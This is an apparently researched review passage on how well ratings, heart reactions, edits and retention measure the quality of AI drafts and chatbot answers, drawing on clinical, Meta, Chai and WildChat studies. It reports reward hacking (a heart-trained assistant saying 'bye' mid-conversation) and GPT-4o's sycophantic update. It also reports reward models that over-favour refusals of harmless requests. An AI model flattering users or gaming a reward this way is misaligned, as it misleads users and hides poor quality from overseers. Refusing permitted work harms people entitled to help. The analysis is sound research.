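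These results can both be right, because the raters and the users faced different choices. A rater has to read both the draft and a colleague's reply to compare them, but a clinician at work could write her own reply, perhaps in two lines, so reading the draft is an extra task. Length may matter for the same reason. Small and colleagues found that the AI replies were longer and harder to read than the professionals' replies, and the news site TechTarget reports that clinicians in the usage study tended to prefer shorter, more readable and informative drafts.

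Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, measured how much of the AI's drafts remained in 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Before the trial, medical and technical experts from several centres had refined the model's instructions until clinicians on the hospital's AI team judged the drafts good enough. Their colleagues then started from the draft in 58% of replies, but only 43% of those replies, or about a quarter of the total, matched at least a tenth of the draft's wording. That share may be too low, because a second measure of overlap gave a median of 58% for the drafts counted as discarded, which is hard to reconcile with almost total deletion.

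Use also varied widely between departments, although the model had the same instructions in all of them. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of replies and oncologists in 21%, so a single quality rating for the whole hospital would have been a poor guide to use in either department. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similar results at other hospitals. Across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, ratings were often good, but in real trials use was low and editing was almost always needed.

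### Feeling quicker and being quicker

A clinician might use a draft because it saves time or because it makes the work feel easier. Physician's Weekly describes a trial by Garcia and colleagues in which 162 clinicians used drafts for an average of 20% of replies. The time they spent reading and writing didn't change. *A Review on Artificial Intelligence as a Solution to Burnout* reports that clinicians in what appears to be the same trial believed they had saved time, and that their average score for how demanding they found the work fell from 61.31 to 47.26. Only 73 clinicians completed surveys both before and after, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to do so. Even if they saved no time, the relief could be real, because starting from a blank page can be tiring.

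The Dutch figures suggest where the time goes. These are medians, so the parts don't add up exactly to the totals.

| Start of the reply | Replies | Reading before starting | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Draft, under 10% match | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |
| Draft, 10% match or more | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |

Clinicians who kept some of the draft wrote faster but took longer to begin, probably because they were reading it. The four-second difference in total time could easily be chance. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego, also found that reading took longer with drafts. Replies became longer, but the time spent replying didn't change.

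*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) timed nine eye doctors in India as they answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors wrote some answers from scratch, edited some AI drafts directly, and corrected others by typing instructions to the model.

| Method | Time per answer | Drafts changed | Time per changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | 52.0 s | – | – |
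| Editing directly | 27.9 s | 23.6% | 50.2 s |
| Giving instructions | 46.4 s | 35.4% | 85.3 s |

Direct editing nearly halved the average time because doctors left some drafts unchanged, and those took only about 21 seconds each. Drafts that they edited took about as long as writing a fresh answer. The doctors rated giving instructions as the least demanding method, although correcting an answer this way took significantly longer than writing one from scratch. The two editing methods changed similar amounts of text, so neither the size of the edits nor the doctors' sense of effort indicated which method was quicker.

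Researchers who study post-editing, the job of correcting machine translations, commonly separate the time a correction takes, the number of changes and the mental effort of deciding what to change. These can differ because finding a fault often takes longer than fixing it. Suppose a translated leaflet tells patients to take a tablet with food when the original says without. The translator changes one word, but only after comparing the whole sentence with the original and perhaps looking up the drug. In the next sentence, six words are obviously in the wrong order, and she moves them all in ten seconds. A count of edits makes the second sentence look much worse, even though the first took her longer.

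The eye doctors found a similar error in a draft for patients, which stated that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. One doctor changed "No" to "Yes" and reworded the rest of the sentence.

### When an edit is a complaint

Most of the eye doctors' edits added or deleted text rather than correcting errors. Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous statements and 9 rewordings. Some edits adapted the text to India, such as changing dollars to rupees, because the researchers hadn't written their prompt with Indian patients in mind.

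Doctors who didn't know how each answer had been written rated AI-assisted answers higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than answers other doctors wrote alone. The AI-assisted answers were almost four times as long. But when doctors edited a draft directly, they typically shortened it, from an average of about 356 characters to 264, and several said that patients prefer short answers. A doctor answering a patient also has to consider whether the patient will read the extra detail that a rater scoring completeness has reason to reward.

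An edit can also show that the text was worth working on. When the eye doctors strongly disagreed with a draft they could edit directly, they commonly deleted all of it and started again. Two rules give a simple picture of the choice:

$$\text{keep the draft if} \quad \text{checking} + \text{fixing} < \text{writing from scratch}$$

$$\text{fix a fault if} \quad \text{harm from leaving it} > \text{trouble of fixing it}$$

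Under these rules, someone who edits a draft has found a fault worth fixing but still thinks the draft is better than starting from scratch. Someone who leaves it unedited may also have seen faults but decided they weren't worth fixing. One eye doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one week because it was "not completely wrong".

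Others may never notice the fault. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* surveyed healthcare professionals about AI-written clinical documents. They checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly.

The amount of text that survives editing can overstate or understate what a draft contributed. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes examples from the San Diego study in which physicians kept a draft's pleasantries but made substantive changes. Counting shared words would credit the draft for the sentences that mattered least. The Dutch study has an opposite example, in which a draft told a patient to wait until a norovirus infection had cleared, after up to three weeks, before sending in a stool sample. The doctor advised waiting four weeks, added some sympathy and a plan for further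 tests, and used almost none of the draft's wording, but the main advice, to wait, was the same.

Kikuta's data on chatbot users provide a way to sort edits by cause. Eight language models each made five guesses at what a user would ask to change next. The best model guessed correctly for 57% of the requests that added no new information, but for only 18% of those that did. A model that can predict a change from the conversation could perhaps have made it in the first place. A request for such a change is therefore better evidence of a fault than a request based on a fact that only the user knew. But a predictable request, such as one to translate the text, may be the user's next step rather than a correction.

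### Learning from edits

Every edit gives a developer a pairwise preference at no extra cost, because the user prefers her own version to the draft. The developer can use these pairs to train a reward model, as with annotators' choices, or train the language model on them directly. The pairs come from people doing real tasks, but a model can learn the wrong thing from them. If a user adds the time of a meeting to an email, the model may learn that good emails contain specific times and start inventing them. Drafts that nobody edits produce no pairs, and treating them as successes would reward faults that users missed or tolerated.

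Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, tested a related approach, which was to train models on replies that clinicians had sent. They estimated the editing each draft would need by comparing it with a reply written by a clinician. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, so low precision means a lot to delete. Recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covers, so low recall means a lot to add. They combined the two in one score:

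$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are averages for three small language models on 300 real patient messages.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 144,000 past conversations with clinicians' replies | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Preference pairs built with AI agents that improved replies | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

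Training on past replies doubled precision but reduced recall, so a clinician would have less to delete and more to add. The F1 score treats these as equal work, which seems doubtful because deleting a sentence is easier than thinking of the question a patient needs to answer. The models were particularly poor at asking such questions, a weakness that high empathy scores wouldn't reveal. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, a separate analysis of AI drafts, likewise found that 37% of replies to general messages fell short in gathering information.

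The scores probably exaggerate how much clinicians would edit. Someone who would have written a different reply may still accept the draft, as the eye doctors did with about three-quarters of the drafts they could edit directly. The original models' F1 score was 0.58 when measured on broad themes, such as empathy or medical planning, instead of specific content, so their drafts often covered the right subjects but with different details.

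The experiment can't show whether models learn more from edits than from ratings, because it used neither. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same drafts, one using clinicians' edits and the other using their ratings. Researchers could then give each copy to a random half of a new group of clinicians and compare how the two halves rated the drafts and what they sent.

### Votes on question-and-answer sites

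On a public question-and-answer site, a text's success depends on its readers, not the person who posts it. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared popular answers on Zhihu (a Chinese site), Quora and Reddit with text that language models generate to be popular. They use "AI preference" to mean the qualities that a model associates with higher engagement, not what human raters prefer.

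They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions. Some questions attract far more readers than others, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels. For 900 questions, they took one real answer at each level and had models from four families write an answer aimed at each level. One of these models, DeepSeek-V3.2, then scored every answer, including its own, for logic (claims, evidence and explanation), affect (emotion and values) and expression (framing, readability and memorable phrasing).

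An upvote is an opinion, like a thumbs-up, so this comparison doesn't strictly show how people use the answers. But readers vote as part of their normal use of the site, without a researcher asking them to. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the engagement level. The AI answers come from DeepSeek.

| Answers | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, subjective questions | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
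| AI, subjective questions | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Real, objective questions | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| AI, objective questions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

When the goal was more engagement, the model increased all three qualities, logic most of all. But real answers with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes. A formula fitted to the AI answers ranked other AI answers almost perfectly (0.95) but could not rank real ones (−0.07).

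Some of this contrast comes from the method, because a model given four different instructions will write four noticeably different answers, whereas real votes also depend on who posted an answer and when. The opposite signs for logic are more informative than the difference in size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that real engagement is more strongly associated with affect and expression, but the correlations for affect are close to zero, so of the three, only expression has a noticeable link to engagement.

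They also developed a method that removes over-explained passages and has a model rewrite the gaps. The method reduced the distance between the scores of AI and real answers by an average of 54.4%. However, DeepSeek both identified the passages to remove and scored the results, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

100 undergraduate and graduate students compared 400 pairs of answers, each pair containing an AI answer and a real user's answer to the same question. They chose which answer looked more like the work of a real user, and which they would prefer to like or endorse. A majority thought the uncorrected AI answer looked more human in only 6.7% of pairs, but preferred it in 60.4%. After the over-explained passages were removed, these figures rose to 31.1% and 67.4%, although the increase in preference could be due to chance.

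The students therefore tended to prefer even the AI answers that Zhang and colleagues had judged over-explained. This may be because someone comparing two answers side by side reads both, while someone scrolling through a site may skip the longer one. The students also only said which answers they would endorse, and their choices had no consequences. A preference for the AI answer over a real one is also weaker evidence if few readers had voted for the real one. Nobody posted the AI answers, so there are no votes on them to compare with the students' choices.

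Published research papers give some idea of how much AI wording authors keep. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 experts to rate passages from papers on language technology alongside versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. Overall, the experts found the improved versions more understandable and exciting, but they also expressed negative views of language models. Across more than 37,000 papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, some wording typical of these models became more common, so many authors seem to have kept it. This trend fits the experts' ratings better than their opinions of the technology, but published papers can't show how much AI wording authors discarded.

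## Do annotators' judgements and in-chat reactions predict what users do next?

Users of Meta's assistant who put heart reactions on its answers on their first day were slightly more likely to use it again in their second week, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The hearts may not have caused them to return. When the researchers trained the assistant to earn more hearts, it earned more but scored lower on a measure of helpfulness that Meta had built from annotators' choices. They didn't test whether annotators' ratings predict whether users return, so the evidence about annotators is less direct.

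### Someone else's request

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write to her landlord saying the rent will be late. She knows how patient he is and whether she gave the same excuse last month. An annotator comparing two drafts knows only what she typed. The annotator may choose the more detailed draft because it looks thorough, while she may want two lines that won't start an argument. The annotator also doesn't have to send the message, so a poor choice doesn't affect him.

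Annotators also usually follow written guidelines. If the guidelines penalise flattery, an annotator may mark down an answer he would have enjoyed as a user, so the ratings partly reflect the developer's own opinion. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators' judgements may therefore not match everyday users' priorities. But guidelines can also improve on users' reactions. Someone who asks about a drug dose may love a confident answer that is wrong, and an annotator told to check it may catch the mistake.

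Annotators who are paid a fixed amount per item also have a reason to decide quickly, especially when the answers are long. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) says that contractors have to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system and may find it hard to judge which ones are engaging. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that annotators judge isolated requests, whereas users' needs change during a conversation. The papers come from Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, and Meta, respectively. Both companies can collect users' reactions very cheaply, which gives them another reason to want those reactions to be useful.

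A heart reaction comes from the person who made the request, so it avoids several of these problems, but like a thumbs-up, it is a stated preference.

### First-day reactions and return

Han and colleagues calculated the share of answers that each new user marked with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down on the first day. They checked whether the user was active 8 to 14 days later. Their analysis adjusts for several other differences between users, including how many prompts they sent on the first day and how often they asked for images.

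The results are odds ratios. The odds of returning are the probability of returning divided by the probability of not returning, so an odds ratio of 1.08 means the odds are 8% higher, not that the probability is eight percentage points higher. The last column below is calculated from an invented baseline return rate of 30%.

| First-day reaction | Odds ratio for a ten-point rise in its share | Return rate after the rise |
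|---|---|---|
| Heart | 1.08 | 31.6% |
| Thumbs-up | 1.05 | 31.0% |
| Thumbs-down | 0.93 | 28.5% |

These differences are small, even though a ten-point rise is a hundred times the average rate (users put hearts on about 0.1% of messages). If two similar people each received ten answers on the first day, and one hearted a single answer while the other hearted none, knowing this would barely improve a guess about which of them will come back.

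The odds ratios are also only associations. Someone who enjoys chatting with an AI companion may give hearts and return often, whatever the quality of a particular answer. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, so a heart may partly reflect what people use the assistant for. Someone with a question about a tax form may be satisfied, give no heart and have no reason to return until next year. Adjusting for the number of prompts doesn't remove this difference between users.

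Even if hearts caused people to return, a 28% increase in hearts would have very little effect. On a base of 0.1%, it adds only 0.028 percentage points, which works out to four or five extra returning users per 100,000 when the odds ratio is applied. A better assistant could have a larger effect, since whatever leads to the extra hearts might also please the many people who never leave one, but the odds ratios don't measure that.

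### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million conversations to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. To test it, they had ten earlier versions of Meta's assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts. Each version's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that the version had produced in an A/B test.

That is impressive for such a rare reaction, although with only ten versions the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta can use the model to reject a new version that users are likely to heart less often. But the 0.95 correlation is between predicted and observed hearts, so even combined with the odds ratios, it doesn't show that the model can predict who comes back.

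Han and colleagues warn that retention can be much harder to model. A heart is a reaction to one answer, whereas a user's return may depend on dozens. The model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone and style.

### Training an assistant to earn hearts

Next, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same. The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model that Meta had trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

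| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to about 1,100 in the moderate version and 1,280 in the aggressive one. The published 95% interval for the smaller increase, converted to a relative change, runs from about 1% to 19%. The increase is less certain than that interval suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users. A few people who give many hearts could account for much of the difference between two groups. The aggressive version's 28% increase is much harder to explain by chance.

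Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness scores as falling by 4% and 16%, but these percentages don't mean much, because only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. The gap between the baseline and the aggressive version is 0.25, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, the gap is 0.07, which implies about 52%. The predicted loss is therefore modest, and Meta doesn't report testing it by asking annotators to compare the three versions.

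The clearest change was that answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their answers, and they said goodbye more often. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said "bye" turn after turn while the user was continuing the conversation.

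Researchers call this reward hacking: raising a measured reward without improving what it is supposed to represent. It arose because people often give a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as an average message to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, although the user had usually decided to leave before the farewell appeared.

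The farewells can't explain most of the 28% increase, however. Even if every added "bye" earned hearts at twice the average rate, the rise in farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase total hearts by only about 2%. The warmer tone probably accounts for most of the increase, which was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be a large part of what people want.

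The experiment supports the claim that hearts and annotators' choices reward somewhat different qualities, but it does not show that users want warmth and annotators want substance. Han and colleagues found that hearts and annotators' choices were positively correlated in general, so they often favour the same answers. Training with more weight on hearts leaves less room to improve helpfulness, so the helpfulness score could fall even if users and annotators wanted exactly the same things. Hearts also come from only about one message in a thousand, and users who wanted a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may have disliked the new version without ever using the heart button.

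The published A/B results don't include retention, so they can't settle whether the users who gave more hearts also came back more often.

### Chai's experiments with conversation length

Chai Research had already tested the link between in-chat behaviour and whether users return in 2023, with a much weaker model than today's models. Users of its app talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues had the chatbot write four replies to each message, and a reward model chose which one the user saw. They trained different reward models on different signals, without paid annotators.

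One test assigned new users to one of three reward models, or to none, and followed them for 30 days. These are the changes compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user would continue the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user wouldn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
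| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. The one that chose replies users wouldn't want to replace barely lengthened conversations but improved retention twice as much. The margins of error on retention were about 4.5 points, so the difference is probably more than noise, although this is a single test. The retry rate didn't predict retention well either. It fell by about 8% in all three versions, while the gain in retention ranged from 12% to 30%.

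In their summary, Irvine and colleagues say the approach made conversations up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. The table doesn't support that link, because conversations were only 16.8% longer in the test with the 30% rise. These are all relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean that retention went from 10% of users to 13%.

Chai also asked users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, and one trained to predict four stars had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of 2.5). A model trained on whether users continued talking lengthened them by 51%. The comparison is unfair to star ratings because a model that predicts continuing has an obvious advantage when the outcome is conversation length. Irvine and colleagues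 report no retention result for the models trained on stars, so those models might have done better on retention, which mattered more to the company.

Slower replies also shortened conversations, by 3% when the researchers added a one-second delay and by 6% when they added two seconds. One chatbot could therefore have longer conversations than another because its server is faster, rather than because it writes better.

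A year later, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported similar 30-day tests of several models on the same app. The researchers measured time spent chatting separately from retention because they thought retention might not match what they cared about. The two measures sometimes gave different results. Retention declined most slowly for a model called Vicuna, but its users spent hardly more time chatting than those of the comparison model.

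The Meta and Chai experiments also had opposite effects: training on heart reactions taught Meta's assistant to close conversations, while training on continued chatting led Chai's to favour replies that kept them going. Someone reading a log could take either signal as a sign of satisfaction, but people who return are not necessarily better off for it.

### Complaints and praise in real conversations

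Users can rate outputs with hearts or stars, but they also react in the chat itself. They write that the code doesn't run, ask for a shorter version or, occasionally, say thank you. Several research teams have looked for this kind of feedback in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs.

These studies disagree about how often follow-up messages contain feedback. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% conveyed no explicit feedback. Jin and colleagues' figures for the whole collection imply that about 38% of follow-ups contained feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback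 in 30 of the 34 second messages.

Much of the gap probably comes from how negative feedback is defined. Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a question about something missing as negative, but many of these would be neutral under a stricter rule. Praise was very rare by any count, as it was among the programmers at Google.

Automatic labelling adds its own errors. When Liu and colleagues asked a small language model to sort messages as positive, negative or neither, the model was right 55% of the time and found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked. The human labellers agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.74), so the task wasn't too vague to label. Peng and colleagues used a stronger model and found few mistakes in a sample of its labels.

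Praise does not always show that a response was good, even when it is correctly labelled as praise. Liu and colleagues compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people test models. In WildChat, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests, as one would expect if users were thanking the model for good work. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it followed the worst-written requests. Many of these were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and the users were praising the model for doing something it should have refused.

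### Does training on this feedback help?

If a user complains that an answer is too vague, a developer can have a model rewrite the answer to address the complaint and then train on the rewrite. But a good model might have written a better answer without the complaint. To test whether the complaints helped, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. It was given the complaint for one set and only the request for the other. They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set.

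These results are for WildChat conversations. MT-Bench has short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed ones. GPT-4 scored both, and higher scores are better.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Towards praised answers and away from criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
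| New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the detailed requests already stated what the user wanted, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences followed those requests less closely. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4o-mini writing better responses than the models trained on its output. Training directly on praise and criticism had mixed results and lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench.

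Jin and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a more favourable result. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on its own rewrites of answers that had drawn complaints. An AI judge, asked to decide as the user would, compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The model won 32.5% of the time before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites made without the complaint, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used it. The complaints therefore account for about 6 of the 20 points gained.

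Much of the gain also depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues used reward models to discard rewrites that scored worse than the original and to select better data. Without this filtering, the judge's verdicts improved by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 when it was used (and the model also received a summary of the user's past preferences). Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, so the method may depend heavily on the kind of judgement it is meant to replace. In the human check, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 73% to 74% of comparisons, but, like annotators, they were judging answers to other people's requests.

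Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid rewriting altogether. They check how the model's view of its own answer changes once it has seen the user's next message. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word), they calculate

$$\text{adjustment} = \ln \frac{P(\text{word, given the request and the next message})}{P(\text{word, given the request alone})}$$

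In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no answer. The model answers yes but adds a sentence, and the user objects. Suppose the objection reduces the probability of the first extra word from 0.8 to 0.2. The adjustment is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, so training makes that word less likely next time. If the user had asked an unrelated question instead, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and the adjustment close to zero. Many changes of subject therefore have almost no effect on training, without anyone needing to label them.

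The gains were mostly modest. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected for feedback, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers. It also improved slightly at maths and coding, creative writing, general knowledge and following instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding questions. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, the larger model gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, and its maths and coding score fell slightly.

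All of these studies tested small models, and none gave the trained model to new users to see whether they kept its answers or came back. An AI judge's preference for the new answers is a reason to run that experiment, but it doesn't show what users would do.

### When users complain about a correct refusal

Users often object when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, even if the refusal is right. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes penalised proper refusals for a similar reason. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety score to counteract the penalty. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour by repeatedly rewarding it, since their method can't distinguish harmful corrections from good ones.

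Peng and colleagues measured how sensitive training can be to these complaints. They trained a reward model on 186,000 reactions in WildChat, sorted into four levels from outright rejection to clear satisfaction. During sorting, they corrected 572 cases (0.3% of the data) in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. They then trained a second version without the corrections and tested how often each gave the right answer the higher score.

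| Test requests | With corrections | Without corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless, so answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |

Peng and colleagues emphasise the top row, where the corrections helped a great deal. But the corrections made the bottom row worse, and the corrected version wrongly favoured a refusal for more than a quarter of harmless requests. A few hundred labels seem to have had more effect on how often the model favours refusals than on how well it can tell when a refusal is right.

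### Do reactions and annotators pick the same answers?

On one test of human preferences between two answers, the larger version of the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on reactions picked the answer people preferred 62.5% of the time. Eight conventional reward models, trained on preference pairs, scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. The model trained only on what users wrote next therefore predicted people's stated choices about as well as models trained on such choices, though none scored far above the 50% expected from guessing.

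Peng and colleagues also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B. When it scored the model's new answers during training, the average across six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for a conventional reward model. Scoring a fixed set of answers collected beforehand had almost no effect (58.6%).

For the reverse comparison, Peng and colleagues took 948 WildChat answers that their reward model hadn't seen and tested whether reward models gave higher scores to those with positive reactions than to ones with negative reactions. Their model did much better than the conventional ones. The gap could mean that annotators' choices miss something users care about, but it could also come from how the test was set up. The labels came from the same sorting procedure as their model's training data, which gave it an advantage. The test also required comparing answers to different requests, which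 models trained on preference pairs don't learn to do. The conventional models might have done badly even if annotators and users had agreed about every answer.

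## Is coming back proof that the user was well served?

A user's return is good evidence that a chatbot gives her something she wants, but weaker evidence that it does her any good. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to" (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). That inference is reasonable for help with spreadsheets, since few people return to a tool that keeps failing. But people also go back to things they would rather do less of. If behaviour can mislead in this way, we can't tell whether a rating is right just by checking whether it agrees with behaviour.

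### Impulse and considered choice

Suppose a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, although she may be hoping he will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to argue that online platforms make the same mistake when they infer what people want from what they do. In the paper's model, this happens even though the platform aims only to make users happy, because it can't tell why someone kept scrolling.

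Each user in the model has two motives. If an item appeals to her impulses, she moves on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, she considers whether to continue. She also decides deliberately whether to open the app, allowing for the time she is likely to waste on it.

Let *p* be the probability that an item triggers the impulse to continue, and *q* the probability, after each item, that she still has a considered wish for more. Each item she wants is worth *v*, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. On average,

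$$\text{items per visit} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she looked at after she'd had enough. The table uses invented values, with *v* at 1.5 and *W* at 1.

| Version of the app | *p* | *q* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items per visit | Net benefit |
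|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More worth seeing | 0 | 6/7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down | 2/3 | 4/5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

An A/B test that measured only the length of visits would score the second and third versions equally, and both above the original, even though one makes the user better off and the other takes away most of the benefit. With the last version, the downsides of a visit outweigh the benefits, so she stops visiting. This is the model's explanation for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

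In this model, coming back is better evidence that the user was well served than staying a long time, because opening the app is a considered choice. In Chai's experiments, too, the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention. But the model's user returns to both seven-item versions, so her return shows only that a visit is worth something to her. It may not show even that, since people also open apps out of boredom or because their phone buzzed.

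The model can't show how often people act on impulse against their considered preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that the considered preference is the real one. But someone who says she regrets an evening of silly videos may have enjoyed it and merely think she ought to regret it. The researchers don't recommend ignoring engagement, because it is sometimes a safe guide, as when a host refills a bowl of salad that guests have emptied.

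### The ChatGPT update that testers liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

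Almost all the evidence before the launch was favourable. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, based on A/B testing that covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The main warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom thought the model felt "slightly off". The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh those impressions against the favourable results. It relied on the results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

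Ratings and use therefore agreed, unlike in Meta's experiment, where training for more heart reactions lowered a score based on annotators' choices. The agreement was weak evidence of quality because the same bias could affect both measures. For example, someone who enjoys hearing that her idea is brilliant may click thumbs-up and return the next day because of the praise.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained almost immediately after the launch. One had asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. It isn't clear why this reaction didn't show up in the A/B test. The people who complained may have been unusual, or the flattery may have become obvious only when users started comparing examples in public. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the test or of the differences it found.

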